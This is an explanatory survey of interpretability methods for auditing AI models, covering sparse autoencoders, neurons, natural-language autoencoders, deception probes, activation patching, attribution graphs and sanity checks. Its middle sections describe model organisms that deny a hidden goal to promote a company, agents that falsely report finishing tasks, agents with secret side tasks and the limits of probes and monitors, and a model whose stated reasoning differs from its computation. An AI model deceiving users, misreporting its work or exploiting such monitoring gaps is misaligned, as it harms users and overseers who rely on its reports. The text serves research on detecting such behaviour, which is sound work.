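The f's are the directions and the a's are their strengths. For any particular input, nearly all the strengths are zero. There are many more directions than numbers in x, so the directions have to overlap.

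For example, an activation of two numbers can represent three concepts whose directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are evenly spaced around a circle. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative results to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the dot product for each is 1 instead of 2. The concepts interfere, so the scheme depends on few being present at once.

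A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder uses the list to build an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W_d is one learned direction. Training adjusts all the W's and b's to minimise the average of

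‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. Suppose the autoencoder can describe an activation with two features, of strengths 3 and 1, and an error of 0.5, or with the first feature alone and an error of 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so using both features is better. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 2.5 and 2.3, so using only the first is better. The choice of λ therefore partly determines which features the autoencoder uses, as does the size of the dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features, 32 times as many as there are numbers in the activation.

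The learned features come without labels. To label one, a program collects passages that activate it strongly, weakly and not at all, and a language model describes what sets the strong ones apart. The program can then test the label by asking a language model to use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. Smith and colleagues warn that averaging these test scores over all features can mislead, because a feature that responds to one rare phrase counts as much as one that is active on a tenth of all tokens. They recommend weighting each score by how often its feature is active.

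### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. Each of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, who may be looking for something that a model represents only rarely.

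They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some parts at or near random starting values. These scored about as well as normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fit and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. In one version, the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That still leaves a lot of room to learn, because such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to one orthogonal to the starting direction. The results are therefore better evidence against the tests than against the autoencoders, and an auditor can't treat a high score on these tests as proof that the features are real.

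Another approach is to test whether the autoencoder helps with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes that read an SAE's features on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the new examples differed from the training data, for instance because they were in another language.

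Smith and colleagues got a similar result for harmful requests. They trained on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested on other jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on these new prompts. The best single feature from the original SAEs did much worse. Probes using about 20 SAE features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the single feature and the linear probe. The team then made research on improving SAEs a lower priority but kept using them as a tool.

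The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before making the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems. SAEs are therefore useful in an audit mainly for suggesting things to check. If the auditor already has a concept and labelled examples of it, an ordinary probe is the better choice.

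### The case for going back to neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to make sense, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

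Cammarata claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, according to inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. When the team kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts that one model selects for each token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

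Using the same limit on error, inneratom-ai tested 23 models and found that larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so someone explaining a single prediction would have far more neurons to examine.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest that earlier researchers should have looked at what a neuron outputs rather than what activates it. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running calculation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John,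 and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is good evidence that many neurons are easier to read than researchers had thought, though Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. The 1% figure does not show how often a neuron does different jobs in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An auditor who switches off one "ethnicity neuron" and sees no effect therefore cannot conclude that the model does not use ethnicity.

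Neurons are practical to use because they require no training beyond the model's own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

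### Descriptions in plain language

With SAE features and neurons, the auditor must still work out what a list of active ones means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that produces text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

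The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers first had to teach the verbaliser to write sensible descriptions, since the original model had never been given an activation in place of a word. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this warm-up, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement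 learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to recover the true activations from the descriptions.

After the warm-up, an NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and fully trained NLAs explain 60–80%. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. This does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. Using artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of the features.

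The training does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the warm-up, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

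A further test changed the meaning of a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the NLA's description suggested that the line would end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. This shows that the description captured something that influenced the output, at least in this example.

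### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, shows a description of the rhyming prompt that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

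Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract statements from the descriptions and check them against the text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and most of the false statements were still related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

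These checks work because anyone can compare a statement about the text with the text. Auditors usually care more about statements such as "the model suspects a test", which they can't check this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Anthropic, which has used NLAs to audit its own models before release, advises looking for themes and confirming them by other methods.

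NLAs also need much more computing than probes. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The auditor has to choose which parts to examine and could miss the important one.

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about a model's activations. It is trained on activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the correct answer. For instance, if the instruction tells a model to talk about quantum mechanics, the trainer knows what the oracle should say when asked about the topic. An auditor can ask directly about the property of interest, but the question can also prompt the oracle to guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained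 oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about a memorable brand name. These oracles were trained on a single, narrow set of questions, so better-trained ones may be more reliable. An NLA receives no question that could prompt a guess, so a concern it mentions is somewhat stronger evidence than one an oracle reports when asked.

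### Why most of a good probe's alarms can be false

One of the model organisms in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who ask about renting computing power, but denies having this goal. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. If a probe achieved the same rates on a million answers from a deployed model, of which 100 were deceptive, it would catch about 94 deceptive answers and wrongly flag about 20,000 honest ones.

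| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive answers | 94 | 6 |
| 999,900 honest answers | 19,998 | 979,902 |

Only 94 of the 20,092 flags are right, which is less than 0.5%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of answers that are deceptive, r is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the share of honest answers it flags. A better probe that caught 95% with 1% false alarms would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so still fewer than 1% would be right. For half the flags to be right, the probe could flag only about one honest answer in 10,600. To show that it was this accurate, an auditor would need to run it on roughly 32,000 honest answers without a single false alarm.

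AUROC does not reveal this problem. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that sometimes told users they had completed tasks when they had not. Its AUROC was 0.979, above the minimum of 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu propose. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the 37 runs that contained false reports. Allowing false alarms on 2% of neutral turns raised the catch rate to 57%. An audit report should therefore state the threshold, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and estimate how common the behaviour is.

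A probe can still be useful as a screen. In the example, reviewers would read about 2% of the million answers and see 94 of the 100 deceptive ones. Probes also need little compute. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents with a secret side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, while the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977 and needed far more compute. The flagged answers could go first to a monitor that uses more compute and then to a person.

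A flagged answer is more likely to be deceptive when there are already grounds for suspicion. At the measured rates, the probe is 47 times as likely to flag a deceptive answer as an honest one. For an answer picked at random from the million, a flag raises the chance of deception from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 214. If tool records and other evidence had already raised that chance to 50%, a flag would raise it to about 98%. This calculation assumes that the flag is independent of the other evidence. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a flag from it too would add much less evidence.

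A lack of flags can be even less informative. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the Bird Labs model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials of the hidden goal, no more than random flagging would have caught. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free customers. An auditor who questioned it only as a free customer would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the model misleads businesses.

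## Tracing how a model computes an answer

A probe might show that a loan model represents an applicant's spare income, but not that the model then compares that figure with the repayments. To test for a step like this, researchers have to intervene partway through the calculation.

### Copying activations between two runs

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads that do this separately. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process the information at each token.

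Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model continues with "Mary". A researcher who wants to know which heads this depends on writes a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The first version is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt. Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
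2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record a score for the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's activation with the one saved from the clean run, and let the later layers calculate as usual.
4. Compare the new score with the score from step 2.

The score is often a difference between two logits, the raw numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Here it would be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A score of 4 means that the model finds "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John", and a score of −1 means that it finds "John" almost three times as likely as "Mary". Lan and colleagues define the effect of patching a part k as

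Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

where F is the score. Dividing Δ(k) by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores gives the share of the behaviour that the patch restores.

Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a gap of 5. Patching head A raises the corrupted score to 3, which restores 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. Patching head B raises it to 2, which restores 60%. The two percentages add up to 140%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

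One possible reason is that the heads' effects overlap. Perhaps A's clean activation adds 4 points and B's adds 3, but the later layers limit the total increase to 5. The researcher can check by reversing the experiment, copying one head's corrupted activation into the clean run. Corrupting A would lower the score only to 2, because B still adds 3 points, and corrupting B would lower it to 3.

| Head | Share restored by patching the corrupted run | Share lost by patching the clean run |
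|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 20% |

The middle column measures what a head can do alone, and the last column measures how much worse the model does without it. When heads are redundant, the middle column makes each one look more important than the last column does. The reverse can happen when two heads depend on each other. If one head finds the repeated name and another uses that information, patching either one alone might restore nothing.

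The shares also depend on which score the researcher uses. If the score is the probability of "Mary", counting only the two names, the same results become 96% for A and 86% for B. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of parts. They also warn that a badly chosen corrupted prompt can produce activations unlike those in normal use, which makes the scores misleading.

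### What a set of parts must do to count as a circuit

Patching can suggest which parts belong to a circuit, and researchers then test the whole set. A circuit is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when every other part has its corrupted activation. It is *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when the circuit's own parts have theirs. It is *minimal* if it contains nothing superfluous, which Lan and colleagues write as

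F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every part k in C

Here F measures the mismatch between the circuit C and the full model M on a set of prompts, so leaving out any part must make the match worse.

Redundancy can make it impossible for a circuit to pass all three tests of sufficiency, necessity and minimality. If components A and B can each produce the whole behaviour alone, a circuit containing only A is sufficient and minimal, but it isn't necessary because B can still produce the behaviour without it. Adding B makes the circuit necessary as well as sufficient, but no longer minimal. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour may also not be the only one that does, since B alone would work as well as A alone. An audit report should therefore state which tests a circuit passed.

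Real models have such backups. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In outline, some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and a final group copies the remaining name. The circuit used 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the team switched off the main copying heads, other heads that had contributed little copied the name instead. Shone and Dunlap found that a model can also recall facts by several paths. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so the paths could still be interpreted.

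The most important neurons in a circuit can often be identified with more certainty than the less important ones. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) started with 1,024 candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and cut them down to 18. Two methods of scoring each neuron's contribution agreed on 42 of the top 50 neurons, but on only 356 of the top 1,024.

### Attribution graphs

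Patching ranks a model's parts but doesn't show what information each one carries. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which aim to show the concepts a model uses on one prompt and how they affect each other. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

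The method starts with a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder in using a few internal features at a time from a large dictionary. But an autoencoder rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

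ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, W₁₃ converts them into a contribution to layer 3, and so on. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In a test on a small research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded cases the original model got wrong and easy cases, where it was over 80% confident.

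The replacement model matches the original on only half the prompts, which is too few to rely on it to explain any given answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and they copy the original's attention patterns instead of explaining them. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the error terms guarantee the match.

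With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. Each earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a connection weight. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 4.5, and the error term, which is unexplained, makes up about 11% of that.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those that play similar roles. Finally, they change a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

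Lindsey and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku represented the state as an intermediate step. However, the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku works out the state but also uses a shortcut at the same time.

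### A stated method and the one the model used

Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 does not match its internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for its answer showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum had to end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

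Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing some of the features. When they suppressed those for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, with the last digit disrupted but the rough size mostly intact. We would expect the 8 if the model were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any exact account of the arithmetic.

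Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning written by hiring models never mentioned race, even when race changed the decision. In the addition case, the graph also shows what the model did instead of the method it described. An auditor shouldn't accept a model's description of its own method without checking it against the model's computation in this way.

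### Why most prompts gave no satisfying account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The published examples come from that quarter.

Some of the method's failures come from how it handles attention. Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information affects where the attention heads attend, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them.

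Error terms can also hide the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with misspellings and erratic capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

Some answers depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. If it invents a fact about someone, the cause may be that these features failed to activate, which a standard graph would not show because it contains only active features. The team found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". To choose such a comparison, an auditor would need some idea of what was missing.

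Even when a graph looks satisfying, the checks on it are fairly coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. In broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

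If an auditor traced 40 refusals by a lender's language model and the same success rate held, about ten of the traces would give a satisfying account. Those ten wouldn't be a fair sample, because the method works better on some kinds of calculation than on others.

### Successors and larger models

Other researchers can now use the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for producing the graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for cross-layer transcoders. But training a transcoder still takes a lot of effort and computing power.

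Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid that drawback by building circuits from the model's own neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. In the task about cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

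An auditor who traces a computation through the model's own neurons doesn't need to replace any part of the model, but still has to ignore most of the neurons to get a readable graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how much of the influence in a graph runs through readable parts instead of error terms when only 10 to 100 parts are active. One published family of transcoders did better than neurons, but another type did not, so it's not yet clear that either approach is generally better.

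The same paper traced signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. To keep the task manageable, the researchers had another language model keep only the candidate neurons related to apology and distress. A graph made this way can show how the expected concepts connect, but the filter would probably have removed any unexpected cause. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], but each graph still applies to a single prompt.

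### From one prompt to the whole model

A graph backed by an intervention can support a claim about one answer, such as that "Austin" depended on a step representing Texas. That may be enough for a developer fixing a particular error, but a regulator needs to know whether the model uses the same steps across a class of cases.

Addition shows how researchers can extend a claim from one prompt to a class of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues examined how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most connections between those features made sense. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in unrelated text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helped Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

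Most classes of prompts are harder to list, and features that seem general are often narrower. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. In rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the cases. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

A clear graph for one applicant is only a reason to test whether the claim about spare income holds for a class of applicants. To test it, an auditor would need to intervene on a random sample of applications from that class and report how often the decision changed as predicted.

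Nobody has a comparable account of a whole model. In principle, a transcoder's weights connect its features in the same way for every prompt, but many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Filtering these out based on which features occur together helps, but it can remove real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections that hold across prompts hard to understand.

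Kästner and Crook hoped that mechanistic explanations would let people predict a system's behaviour in untested situations. Circuit tracing has made something like this possible for narrow tasks such as addition. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important calculations in a safety audit, so failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Who can read a circuit, and at what cost

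Explainable AI was supposed to give people reasons for the decisions that affect them, but attribution graphs do this poorly. Even after pruning, a graph that explains one token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their interactive viewer takes time to learn.

A specialist can turn the graph into a simple diagram, but the reader then has to trust the specialist's choices. The diagrams published by Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts they consider dull but necessary, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They chose not to measure whether the parts shown are enough to produce the behaviour. They also mislabelled some features involved in adding numbers, where it is unusually easy to check what a feature does, and they expect labels to be harder to get right for behaviours such as refusals.

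Much of the work requires skilled people to read examples for each important feature, decide which features belong together and design interventions. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method could handle every case. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and proposes grouping features by how they respond to prompts that vary one concept. Its author tested this on two circuits about capital cities, which is too few to tell whether it would work in an audit. Each graph explains one token, so fully explaining a 200-token rejection letter would take 200 graphs. An auditor would have to pick the few tokens that state the decision.

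### Trying the methods in finance

Banks are interested in these methods because they must justify decisions to customers and regulators. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, both quantitative analysts at Barclays, tried several of them on financial text. They believed theirs was the first such application in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already applied the field's methods to financial services.

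Their patching experiment used GPT-2 small and short statements about finance. Certain heads in layers 8 and 10 strengthened the correct answers, and some in layer 9 weakened them. The experiment ranks heads one at a time and doesn't test whether the highlighted heads are necessary or are sufficient together, so they are only candidates for a circuit.

The corrupted prompt, as the paper describes it, also has a problem. The clean version states that if revenue grows steadily, the stock price will likely "increase", and the corrupted version changes that last word to "decrease". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations before the last word are identical in both versions, and copying them across could not change its prediction of that word. The paper's heat map does show effects, so the actual prompts may have differed in some other way. A clearer test would change "grows" to "falls"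 and have the model predict the last word.

Tatsat and Shater also used sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. In one experiment, they flagged biased wording in loan texts by measuring the share of activity that came from bias-related features. Three invented sentences with remarks about women or single mothers scored 0.36 to 0.41, and two neutral ones scored 0.25 to 0.28. The test used only five sentences, and the bias was plain in the text. It showed whether the tool could detect prejudiced language, not whether a lending model's decisions depend on sex.

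In the steering experiment, which had more data, the researchers strengthened a feature related to credit risk while Gemma-2B rated the sentiment of financial statements that people had labelled. The number of "very positive" statements the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This suggests that steering has a practical use, but the comparison was with the same model and prompt without steering. A clearer prompt might have helped as much, and a better classifier isn't necessarily easier to audit.

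Tatsat and Shater call manual circuit analysis infeasible for large models and say that automated tools are at an early stage. They have continued to promote the approach, publishing *Beyond the black box* (2026) in the trade publication Risk.net in September 2026 and discussing a method for monitoring AI in October on Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026). The 2025 experiments show that a bank's analysts can apply the tools to financial text, but they did not trace a real credit decision from the application to the answer. An auditor would need such a trace to check a bank's claim about how its model decides.

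## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A bank might give an auditor a trace of a real credit decision, some heat maps, and a list of internal features. These may all look reasonable and still be wrong. The auditor should check whether the same methods would produce similar results from a model that had learned nothing, whether another explanation fits equally well, whether the explanation predicts what the model will do, and who produced the explanation.

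### Comparing with an untrained model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the classifier at all. They made a map for a picture, then replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output, and made the map again after each stage. A classifier with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that stays the same does not explain what the trained classifier learned.

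Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the team randomised, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's later layers.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. The outline stayed because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the shapes in the picture remain visible in the map. Someone who saw the bird there might conclude that the model had recognised it.

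The team also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as support for the network's answer. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The plain gradient passes, yet it can be zero for an input that strongly affected the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own method, found that randomising the weights greatly changed the maps, and inferred that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they represent the model's reasons correctly.

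Methods that read activations can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such failures to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

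The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, p is about 0.01 if none does as well as the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on probes for BERT, an early language model from Google. At every layer, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies. A random network still carries traces of the words that went in, and a probe can learn from those. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than those on random copies only at the middle layers. The sentiment probes' accuracy was therefore poor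 evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, although the model may have.

An auditor could run the same check on a probe that predicts applicants' ethnicity from a loan model's activations. If the probe does almost as well on a copy of the model with random weights, the information probably came from the names and postcodes in the applications. The original model's activations contain that information, but the probe's success is little evidence that the model learned to infer ethnicity.

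### Whether a different explanation fits as well

Attribution methods can give different results because they measure different things, but explanations of a network's internal steps can conflict even when they address the same question and pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0.

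The team tried every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that behaved like each step. To test a match, they changed the activations and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

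Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. But networks that had learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A large language model is much bigger than these networks and has also learned far more, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be less serious in large models, but want that demonstrated.

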